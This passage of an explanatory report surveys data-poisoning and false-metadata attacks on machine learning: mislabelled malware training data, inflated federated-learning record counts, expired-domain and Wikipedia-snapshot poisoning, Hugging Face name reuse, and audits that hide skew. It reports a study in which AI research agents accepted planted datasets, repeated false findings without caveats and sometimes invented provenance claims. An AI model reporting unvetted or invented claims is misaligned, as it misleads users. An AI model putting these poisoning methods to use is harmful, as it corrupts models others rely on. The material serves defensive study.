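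Lan and colleagues then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack to avoid contaminating public data. They trained detectors on about 33,000 apps, half of them malware, with some of the harmless apps falsely labelled as malware. The table shows the average share of malware that each detector caught when it was set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless apps.

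| Detector | No false labels | 1% of training set | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, Drebin | 60% | 57% | 48% | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees, Drebin | 85% | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 55% | 43% | 15% | 8% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 60% | 56% | 53% | 41% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 68% | 66% | 67% | 56% |

Detection falls because the false labels train a model to give ordinary apps higher malware scores. To keep false alarms at one in a thousand, the developer has to raise the threshold, and more real malware then scores below it.

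With 1% of the training set mislabelled, only the neural network's performance dropped much. Even that 12-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 13.5 points between runs, so the claim that 1% is enough to cripple a detector looks too strong. Mislabelling 20% is an extreme attack. Half the training set is malware, so the attacker would have to get about two in five of the harmless apps mislabelled.

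Making a detector misjudge one chosen app takes far fewer false labels. Lan and colleagues picked TikTok and added five slight variants of it, all labelled as malware, to the training set, where they made up 0.015% of the data. With false alarms allowed on 1% of harmless apps, the detectors flagged the real TikTok in 80% to 100% of runs and caught about as much malware as before. This attack adds mislabelled neighbours of the target to the training set, whereas omission attacks remove the target's existing neighbours.

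The results were more mixed when false alarms were held to 0.1%. Five variants were enough to make the random forests flag TikTok in 80% to 90% of runs and the neural network in 60%, but they were never enough for the boosted trees. The support vector machine didn't flag TikTok even with 1,000 variants.

TikTok was the only target, and its variants existed only as lists of features. A real attacker would have to build working variants. Antivirus companies could also recognise genuine copies of an app by their original digital signature, which repackaging breaks.

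The researchers also tried a defence that looks for examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. It didn't reliably stop the targeted attack, probably because the variants are one another's nearest neighbours and all carry the same false label. Even with no attack, the defence cut the share of malware that the MalScan detector caught from 67% to 19% at the stricter false-alarm setting.

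### Record counts in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. The NSA and its partners recommend the method for protecting privacy. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own records and sends a server the resulting settings $\theta_k$, along with the number of records it holds, $n_k$. The server then combines the settings into a weighted average:

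$$\theta=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,\theta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The weights are meant to give clients with more data more influence. But the server has no access to the data, so it has to rely on the $n_k$ that each client reports. If the two clinics trained a model this way, Clinic B's 10,000 scans would give it 10% of the weight, but it could get 90% by declaring 810,000. If its software mistakenly reported only 1,000 scans, it would get about 1%.

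*Federated Learning* (2021), a survey from a signal processing perspective, calls this a challenge unique to federated learning because an unreliable client can corrupt both its own contribution and how the server processes it.

The second kind of corruption can defeat the usual protections. To limit the effect of bad updates, a server may use a median instead of an average, since a single extreme value can't move a median far. But if the server weights the median by the record counts that clients report, a client with more than half the total weight determines the result alone. A client can get that weight by claiming more than $H$ records, where $H$ is the total held by the other clients.

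Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested this on recognising the handwritten digits in MNIST, with 60,000 training images divided among 100 clients, and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with the lines divided by speaker. In one version of the attack, a single client declared 10 million records and sent back the shared model with the sign of every parameter reversed. On MNIST, the declared count gave the client more than 99% of the weight. Accuracy quickly fell whether the server used an average, a median or a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values).

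The server could ignore the counts, but this made the models less accurate when there was no attack, especially with the median. Portnoy and colleagues suggest capping the counts instead. The developer decides what share of clients might be dishonest and how much of the weight that share may hold, and the server uses the highest cap that keeps within those limits. Suppose nine clients have 1,000 records each and a tenth client claims 10 million. If no single client may hold more than a quarter of the weight, the cap is 3,000, which is a quarter of the new total of 12,000.

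In the experiments, models trained with capped counts were about as accurate as models trained with true counts when every client was honest. Combined with a median or trimmed mean, capped counts also kept the model accurate when 10% of clients attacked. The server still needs the median or trimmed mean, because the cap limits only a bad update's weight. The cap also applies to honest clients, so a large hospital that really has 10 million records would be counted as having 3,000.

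Smaller exaggerations of record counts are harder to stop. In *UA-FedRec* (2022), an attack on news recommendation, dishonest clients declare at most four standard deviations more than the average count. In one dataset, the average and standard deviation were both about 3 records, which allows a claim of about 15. The largest honest client had 62, so a check for unusually large counts would not single out the attackers.

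A client can also make a tiny dataset look normal. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) tests this "weight attack" with 20 clients on CIFAR-10. In one of its tests, eight attackers held 100 images each but had the same weight as honest clients with 2,500, so they had 40% of the total weight with only 2.6% of the images. The attack reduced accuracy by about 20% under two established defences, compared with 2% to 5% for two standard attacks. A cap wouldn't help, because no count was unusually high. Some of the loss may be due to missing data, though, since 20 honest clients would have held 50,000 images and these clients held only 30,800.

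Later defences try to avoid using the counts. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) drops the assumption that the server knows how much data each client has. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), the server learns during training how much weight to give each client, but it still uses another figure that clients report, their model's error. In a test with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, the attackers reported errors slightly lower than the honest average. This gave them extra weight for a while, but the server eventually reduced their weight to zero.

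### Source tags in language-model pretraining

A language model usually learns from the text of a web page without its address, so a false source can affect the model only through how the data is filtered and weighted. Metadata conditioning instead includes the source in the model's input. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without the site's name.

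The method makes training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reached the same average score on ten tests as a standard model trained on 50% more data. The method also lets users steer the model. On a test of common sense, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no tag, 60.9% with the tag of a trivia site and 53.6% with the tag of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The researchers ran these tests after the final phase, so that phase doesn't erase what the model has learned about each source.

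Replacing every site name with a random string gave an equally good average score. The strings did not identify the real sites, but documents from the same site still shared a tag. This suggests that renaming a whole group does little harm, while moving documents from one group to another could do more, as it did with the clinics. But a developer who later uses the name "wikipedia.org" to steer the model needs that name to have been correct in the training data.

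The effect should also be smaller for larger sources. Suppose a site has 10,000 genuine documents in the collection, and someone gives its tag to 1,000 documents from elsewhere. One in eleven documents with that tag is now mislabeled, and a model that learns the pattern accurately will reflect this mix when given the tag. If the site had a million genuine documents, the same tampering would mislabel about 0.1% of the documents with its tag.

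A false tag might also make a model learn bad text more readily. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources. They cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a special marker in front of invented biographies helped a model memorise them. If a trusted site's name works like that marker, tagging propaganda with the name could help a model memorise the propaganda.

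There is better evidence that models come to depend on tags. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with tags from start to finish averaged only 50.3 when tested without them, against 55.7 for standard training. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained small models on artificial sentences from 32 related grammars. For some of the models, half the training sentences were preceded by codes identifying the grammar. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a code, and checked whether it could complete the sentence grammatically.

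| Symbols given | Trained without codes | Trained with full codes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 50 | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with codes had not learned to identify the grammar from a few symbols, presumably because the code usually identified it already. A false tag would probably mislead such a model most when the text is short. But this is a guess, because Higuchi and colleagues removed the codes rather than falsifying them.

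Developers can also feed a model metadata other than site names. Earlier researchers used dates and languages as tags, and Fan and colleagues found that precise quality scores work about as well as site names. With either one, a model trained on 60 billion tokens (pieces of text) matched the results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse scores, with only three levels, made no noticeable difference. When developers train a model with quality scores, a false score could both let a bad document into the collection and affect what the model learns from it.

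Nobody appears to have published a test of false source tags in pretraining, so the harms described here are inferred from experiments with correct, scrambled or missing tags. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that almost all poisoning research concerns data that an attacker inserts or substitutes. A first test of false tags could be fairly small, since Gao and colleagues saw gains from tags even in a model with 600 million parameters. Researchers could train one model with correct tags and another with a known share of documents tagged with the wrong site, then compare the models' answers with and without the tags.

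## Links and dataset descriptions that no longer match the data

A correct link can become false without anyone editing it, because the content at the address can change. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Curators publish links because storing billions of images is expensive, and copyright or privacy rules may stop them from distributing copies. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pairs of links and captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes.

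The curator collects the captions and checks the list of links once, but users may download the images years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe an attack that exploits this delay. They call it split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different content at the same address.

### Buying the domains behind the links

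Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name. The buyer then controls what every link to that domain returns. Suppose a public dataset lists links to a clinic's scans, each with a correct diagnosis. The clinic moves to a new website and lets the old domain expire. A buyer puts healthy scans at the addresses listed as "diseased". Anyone who downloads the dataset after that trains on false labels, even though the list hasn't changed since the curator checked it.

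The buyer could also do harm using only genuine scans. If they had saved copies of the originals, they could serve them at most of the addresses and return a "not found" error for half of the diseased patients. This omission attack would look like the ordinary dead links that people expect in an old list.

To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They checked which expired domains a registrar was selling, left out those that resellers already held, and ranked the rest by images per dollar. The last column of the table multiplies the share of the dataset that $1,000 would buy by the dataset's size.

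| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 200 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
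| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

The first few purchases are the best value. An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

Older datasets tend to have more expired links, but new ones can too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that someone could already control 0.1% of it by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the links, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

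Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so the researchers also measured how often the datasets are downloaded. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's links on the purchased domains and those links made up at least half of its requests to those domains. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned only errors, but an attacker could have poisoned all of these downloads.

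The buyer can change the images but not the captions, which limits the attack. To test whether it still works, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with captions. They chose images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases, though this figure is rough because it comes from a single trained model and ten target labels. When the aim was to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

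### Signs of a real attack, and what curators changed

Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already done this by searching for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. When they compared how the images looked, only one domain in CC-3M with more than ten images fitted the pattern. A reseller had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. The reseller probably wasn't targeting any model, but people who downloaded the dataset would still have got the advertisement paired with the original captions.

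One study found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45%, had changed between November 2021 and August 2022. Its test counted even small differences as changes. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

The search found no real attack in either dataset. This is reasonable evidence against a large attack through expired domains, but the search could have missed a small one, since 1,000 malicious replacements would be hard to spot among 183 million changes. It would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying it.

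After Carlini and colleagues warned the curators, six of the lists (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets) gained cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check hashes. But three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

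The NSA and its partners now recommend hashes too. They also ask curators to download their own datasets again from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed. For a dataset like LAION-400M, this could mean reviewing more than 100 million images. A curator would probably have to remove most of the changed items without looking at them, which would itself change the mix of images.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

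An attacker who can't buy a website may still be able to change it for a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, although volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers usually train on snapshots, which are full copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a false statement is on a page when the snapshot program copies it, the statement stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to land just before the page is copied.

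The attacker needs to know when the program will reach a particular article. Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, but several jobs work through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. If a snapshot starts at time $t_0$, the program should reach article $i$ at about

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where "prev" marks the times for the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article 14 hours and 20 minutes after the last start, it should take about as long this time. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs the site, publishes the start times. It doesn't publish the time for each article, but an attacker can work it out from the edits. If the snapshot contains an edit made at 14:05 and lacks one made at 14:40, the program copied the page between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles in the same job narrow the interval further.

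Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time a Wikipedia edit to within about an hour of when the page is copied. In 18 months of edit history, they found that about 32% of the bad edits volunteers undid had lasted longer than an hour. They made no edits themselves because that would have harmed Wikipedia.

They combined the two findings to estimate how many malicious edits would end up in a snapshot. For each article they calculated the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied it, $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. If $D$ is the set of articles and the attacker shifts every edit by an amount $a$ to correct for errors in the prediction, the share that succeeds is at least

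$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_{\text{rev},i}\big)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[\hat t_i+a\le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the edit is certainly early enough and 0 otherwise. The term $p_{\text{rev},i}$ is the chance that someone undoes the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. With the best value of $a$, the result is 0.065.

This is the source of the widely quoted claim that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. The figure is a success rate per edit. Someone who changed 1,000 typical articles would get about 65 of the changes into the snapshot, and poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would mean vandalising all of it. Wikipedia would block such an attacker long before that, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. For a few chosen articles, the estimate is probably too low. It assumes a single attempt per article and counts every doubtful case as a failure. It is also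 based on how quickly volunteers undo the bad edits they notice, so it leaves out false statements that nobody notices, which can reach the snapshot without careful timing.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 had a higher success rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing is easier to predict. Language models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia in these languages because there is less other text.

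The curator can defend against frontrunning by requiring an attacker's edit to survive longer before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, given that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Holding each snapshot for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would catch about 90% of bad edits.

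Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but it isn't clear that the snapshot process changed. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners still said the snapshots were taken at known times, and recommended the same two defences. They may have relied on the 2023 paper for this, since they cite it for the attack. For crawls of the wider web, they admit that there are no trusted editors and no original version to check against. They advise trusting a caption only if the same image and caption appear on many sites, and they tell organisations that can't check the data not to use it.

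### Reusing trusted names on a model hub

A trusted name can also come to refer to a different model. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, developers' programs fetch a model by its account and model names, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of an account that its owner had deleted. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old name.

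If the original owner deletes the account, programs that use the model stop working, which alerts their developers. A transfer is more dangerous because developers may get no such warning. When one organisation hands its models to another, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to update their code. If the first organisation then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirection stops and the same code fetches the attacker's model.

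Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both platforms still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered the abandoned names and uploaded models with hidden code, which gave them access to the computing environment on each. Google now searches for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment.

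The demonstrations used models, so they are only indirect evidence about datasets. But a training script that fetches a dataset by name relies on that name in the same way, and the developer could prevent the substitution by checking a hash of the files.

### Misleading README files and three research agents

An attacker doesn't need to take over a trusted name if people will accept an unknown dataset with a convincing description. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI agents would accept such a dataset. An agent is a program built around a language model that can search for data, write code and carry out an analysis. The researchers used three commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro).

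The agents retrieved the datasets to analyse them, and nobody trained a model on the data. The researchers altered both the data and the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't test false metadata alone.

The altered datasets were based on real ones on five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. The altered hiring data, for example, included invented studies from after 2021, when the original data ended. In the motivation data, people's reported scores were changed. Every altered dataset came with a misleading README, the text file that introduces a dataset to its users. The README for the motivation data criticised the methods of the genuine study and described improvements that nobody had made.

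Each topic had two altered versions of the data, one contradicting what the original data supported and one exaggerating it. In each run, the agent received one of three prompts, ranging from a single neutral sentence to detailed instructions for a critical analysis. None of them mentioned a dataset. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the prompts. Three agents, five topics, two versions, three prompts and five repetitions made 450 runs.

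The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, they reported its false findings without any caveat, which Gyevnár and colleagues count as full success for the attacker. In another 9.78%, they reported false findings but expressed some doubt. They flagged a problem with the data in only 6% of runs (27 of 450), and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error. The two versions worked about equally well, so an attacker could apparently push the conclusion in either direction.

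| | Full success for the attacker | Problem flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

More critical prompts reduced false conclusions, but not by making the agents better at recognising manipulation. The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61% with the shortest prompt to 27% with the most critical one, while detection stayed below 9%. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this fall to agents not downloading the dataset, but downloads fell only from 91% to 77%, which on its own would have lowered the share of false conclusions to about 52%. This suggests that most of the improvement came from runs in which agents did download the dataset. In these runs, agents often avoided a false conclusion because they judged the data unsuitable for the more demanding analysis.

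Because every altered dataset had a misleading README, the results can't show how much of the damage came from the README. It seems to have mattered, since some agents repeated its criticisms of the genuine dataset and trusted the altered one instead. Others went further than the README. One claimed that the altered dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose plan was filed in advance. Running the same test with honest descriptions of the altered data would separate the effect of the README from the effect of the data.

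The setting may also have made the attack easier. To keep false data off the public internet, the researchers used private repositories and gave the agents a special search tool, with instructions to try it first. All five topics were social questions on which experts disagree or the evidence is changing. A language model graded the runs, although a researcher checked a tenth of them and the two sets of grades agreed well.

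### The persona and the provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences in a second set of 450 runs, using only the shortest prompt. The first was a "scientist persona", an instruction to be honest, rigorous and critical. The second kept the persona and added a provenance audit, in which the agent makes five checks before giving the dataset an overall risk rating:

- whether credible publications use the dataset
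- whether its downloads, stars and other signs of popularity look trustworthy
- whether simple statistics reveal anomalies, such as impossible values
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same subject
- whether someone may have manipulated it deliberately.

| 150 runs each | Altered data used | False findings, with or without a caveat | Problem flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
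| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

Full success was 16.67% with the persona and zero with the audit. The persona mostly led agents to add caveats to false findings, while the audit more often kept the data out of the analysis. Zero in 150 runs is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Agents also reported false findings with a caveat in 13 of those 150 runs.

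The agents often disagreed about which datasets were suspicious, so combining their flags improved detection. Counting a dataset as suspicious if at least one of the three agents flagged it raised detection to 72% with the persona and 96% with the audit, but it would also produce more false alarms. In three runs with the audit, agents advised against using a genuine dataset because it contained real anomalies.

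It's harder to tell which part of the audit was responsible for its results. In a statistical analysis, disagreement with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. But the agents produced both the five scores and the overall rating, so the analysis mainly describes how they weighed their own checks. The audit also warned the agents that someone might have manipulated the data, and the researchers didn't test that warning on its own. An attacker who knew about the audit could also prepare for it by buying downloads or removing obvious anomalies.

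### Agents that choose training data

An agent that collects training data would also search public repositories, read descriptions and decide what to download, so the experiment gives some reason to expect that it could download a planted dataset with a good description. Gyevnár and colleagues mention altered data reaching a model's training set only as a possibility, and their 49.56% figure does not estimate how often a model would learn something false. A dataset that could determine the result of an analysis may be a tiny part of a large training mixture. It could matter much more if a developer adapts a model to a narrow task using only one or two datasets.

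The audit's zero doesn't carry over to training either. An agent writing a report can use doubtful data and warn the reader, but if an agent passes those data on for training, the model learns from them as it does from any others, even if the agent attaches a warning. The more relevant figure for training is the 40% of audited runs in which agents still used the altered data. That figure could be too high, since an analyst may reasonably include suspect data for comparison, while an agent choosing training data could leave them out.

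## Why ordinary tests do not show the damage

Developers normally evaluate a model on a held-out test set before releasing it, and developers of language models also run public benchmarks. A model trained on skewed or mislabelled data can do well on both, and sometimes scores higher than a sound model would.

### Test sets with the same skew

A random split gives the test set the same mix as the training set, so the selection formula applies equally to both. With half of Clinic B's diseased scans missing, a model that can tell the clinics apart gives a 43% risk to a Clinic B patient whose true risk is 60%. In a test set from the same collection, 43% of such patients are diseased, so a developer who compares the predicted risks with the outcomes will find that they agree.

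Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem in real chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from those two sites, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

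The 0.931 score on the pooled data was misleading, because the same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. In the pooled data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans had pneumonia labels, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. So if you pick one scan with pneumonia and one without at random, there is about a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to put such a pair in the right order. Ranking the scans by hospital, without looking at the images, scored 0.861.

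Neural networks can easily recognise which hospital a scan came from. One trained by Zech and colleagues was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. The metal token that technicians place on a patient to mark left or right helped identify the hospital, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network could tell scans from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards every time. The emergency department's machines stored images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

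The researchers then ran an experiment that changed only the sampling, by varying how pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each site and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
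| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The skew raised the internal score by up to 0.16 and brought no benefit in Indiana. A developer who chose between these cohorts by internal score would pick the most skewed one. The evidence that the skew made the model worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

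Early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of the problem. Their developers often took scans of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their model had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's account of the work, describes this as accuracy falling by half, although the model actually lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

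DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images, expecting data from a single region to be safer, but the AUC fell from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on the first dataset. Neither simpler models nor stricter labels closed the gap.

The cues included left and right markers, image borders and the height of the patient's shoulders. In one test, moving the marker from a positive image to a negative one multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million.

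These models are old, and DeGrave thought that hospitals rarely or never used the COVID-19 ones to treat patients, but the problem has outlasted them. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, published in 2026, studies scanners that build images from the sound tissue emits when a laser pulse heats it. It deals mainly with cues from differences between two devices, but warns that a single device could also produce such cues. If a clinic scans its diseased patients first and its healthy ones months later, a model could learn to recognise the ageing of the sensor. A random split would put the same cue in the test set.

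Not every collection has such obvious cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other cues.

### Small groups in a large average

Suppose Clinic B has 2,000 diseased patients, and damage to the training data lowers the share that the model detects from 80% to 60%. The model now misses 800 of them instead of 400. Overall accuracy is measured over 100,000 patients, so the 400 extra misses lower it by only 0.4 percentage points.

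A test set of 10,000 scans with the same mix would contain about 40 of these extra errors, lowering accuracy by about 0.4 points. If the model is about 95% accurate, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so a drop of that size could be chance. About 200 of the test scans are diseased scans from Clinic B. Accuracy on those drops by 20 points, with a standard error of about 3, so a developer who checked them separately would almost certainly notice the drop.

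The overall score may not change by even 0.4 points if the test set has the same gap as the training data. Suppose the drop came from deleting a random half of Clinic B's diseased scans before the data was split into training and test sets. Across the whole collection, a sound model would have missed 400 of Clinic B's 2,000 diseased scans. The damaged model misses 400 of the 1,000 that remain, so the number of recorded misses is the same. The other 400 scans it would have missed are no longer in the data. The test would correctly put Clinic B's detection rate at 60%, but a developer with no sound model for comparison might conclude that the clinic's scans are just harder to read.

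In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested whether harm to one group shows up in a model's average performance. They trained models on a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays after changing some of one group's pneumonia labels to "no finding", but kept the test labels correct. In one experiment, the group was patients aged 20 or under, who made up 6% of the training set. Mislabeling 75% of that group's pneumonia scans significantly raised the share of its cases that the model missed, but did not significantly change the model's overall performance.

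The group's own AUC didn't change significantly either. If someone falsifies a random share $r$ of a group's positive labels, a model that learns the labels accurately will estimate

$$\text{learned risk}=(1-r)\times\text{true risk}$$

With $r$ = 0.75, a patient with a true risk of 80% gets a score of 20%. Every patient in the group loses the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The AUC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change even though many patients drop below the threshold for follow-up. The deletion at Clinic B also leaves the AUC unchanged, because halving everyone's odds preserves their order. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of pneumonia in children, warns that a model can keep ranking patients well while its decisions and stated confidence become unreliable.

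Comparing groups can also mislead. Before the attack, the model missed a smaller share of cases in the youngest group than in patients overall. With half of the youngest group's positive labels falsified, the group's miss rate was still 4 points below the overall rate, and with 75% falsified, it was 5 points above. Somewhere between those levels the two rates are equal, and an audit for equal miss rates would pass the model despite the attack.

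Kulkarni and colleagues detected the attack by comparing the group's miss rate with that of an unattacked model, so their description of it as undetectable is too strong. The lack of a significant overall change is also weaker evidence when the target group is large. Women made up 44% of the training set, so if the model missed more of them, its overall miss rate must have risen unless it missed fewer men. The experiment may have been too small to show the increase.

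### Subgroup audits that use false tags

Measuring each clinic separately solves the averaging problem only if the clinic tags are right. If a share $m$ of the diseased test scans tagged "B" really come from Clinic A, the audit measures a blend of the two detection rates:

$$\text{measured rate for B}=(1-m)\,r_B+m\,r_A$$

If the true rate is 80% at Clinic A and 60% at Clinic B, but half of the records tagged Clinic B come from Clinic A, the audit will show 70% for Clinic B, which hides half of the gap. An error in an import script could cause this mislabeling.

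Someone who chooses which tags to change can do much more. The damaged model misses 800 of Clinic B's 2,000 diseased patients. If someone uses a similar model to find 600 of the missed patients' scans and retags them as Clinic A's, the records change as follows.

| | Diseased scans | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, true tags | 9,000 | 7,200 | 80% |
| Clinic B, true tags | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
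| Clinic A, false tags | 9,600 | 7,200 | 75% |
| Clinic B, false tags | 1,400 | 1,200 | 86% |

According to the audit, the model now works better at Clinic B, so a developer who trusted the audit would focus the next round of improvements on the wrong clinic.

This calculation assumes that the model receives only the images. If it also receives the tags, false tags can raise its test score. When 1,000 of Clinic B's diseased scans carry Clinic A's tag, as in the earlier retagging example, the model can use a mismatch between image and tag as a sign of disease. The test set contains the same mismatches, so the model detects all of those scans, along with perhaps 80% of Clinic A's own diseased scans and 60% of those still tagged B. In total it detects 8,800 of 11,000 diseased scans, or 80%, the same as a sound model that detects 80% at each clinic. After release, the tags are correct and the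 mismatches disappear, so the model detects only 60% of Clinic B's diseased patients and 76% overall.

These figures are worked examples, not measurements. The closest experimental evidence is about labels. Kulkarni and colleagues could measure the harm only because their test sets had correct labels. If a developer split the collection into training and test sets after someone had falsified the labels, the test set would contain false labels too, and the test would often count the model as correct when it called a diseased patient healthy.

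Kulkarni and colleagues point out that networks can work out a patient's sex or age from an X-ray, so an attacker can find the members of a group even when the dataset doesn't record who belongs to it. A developer using such a dataset may never measure the model's performance on that group.

### Benchmarks that ask about something else

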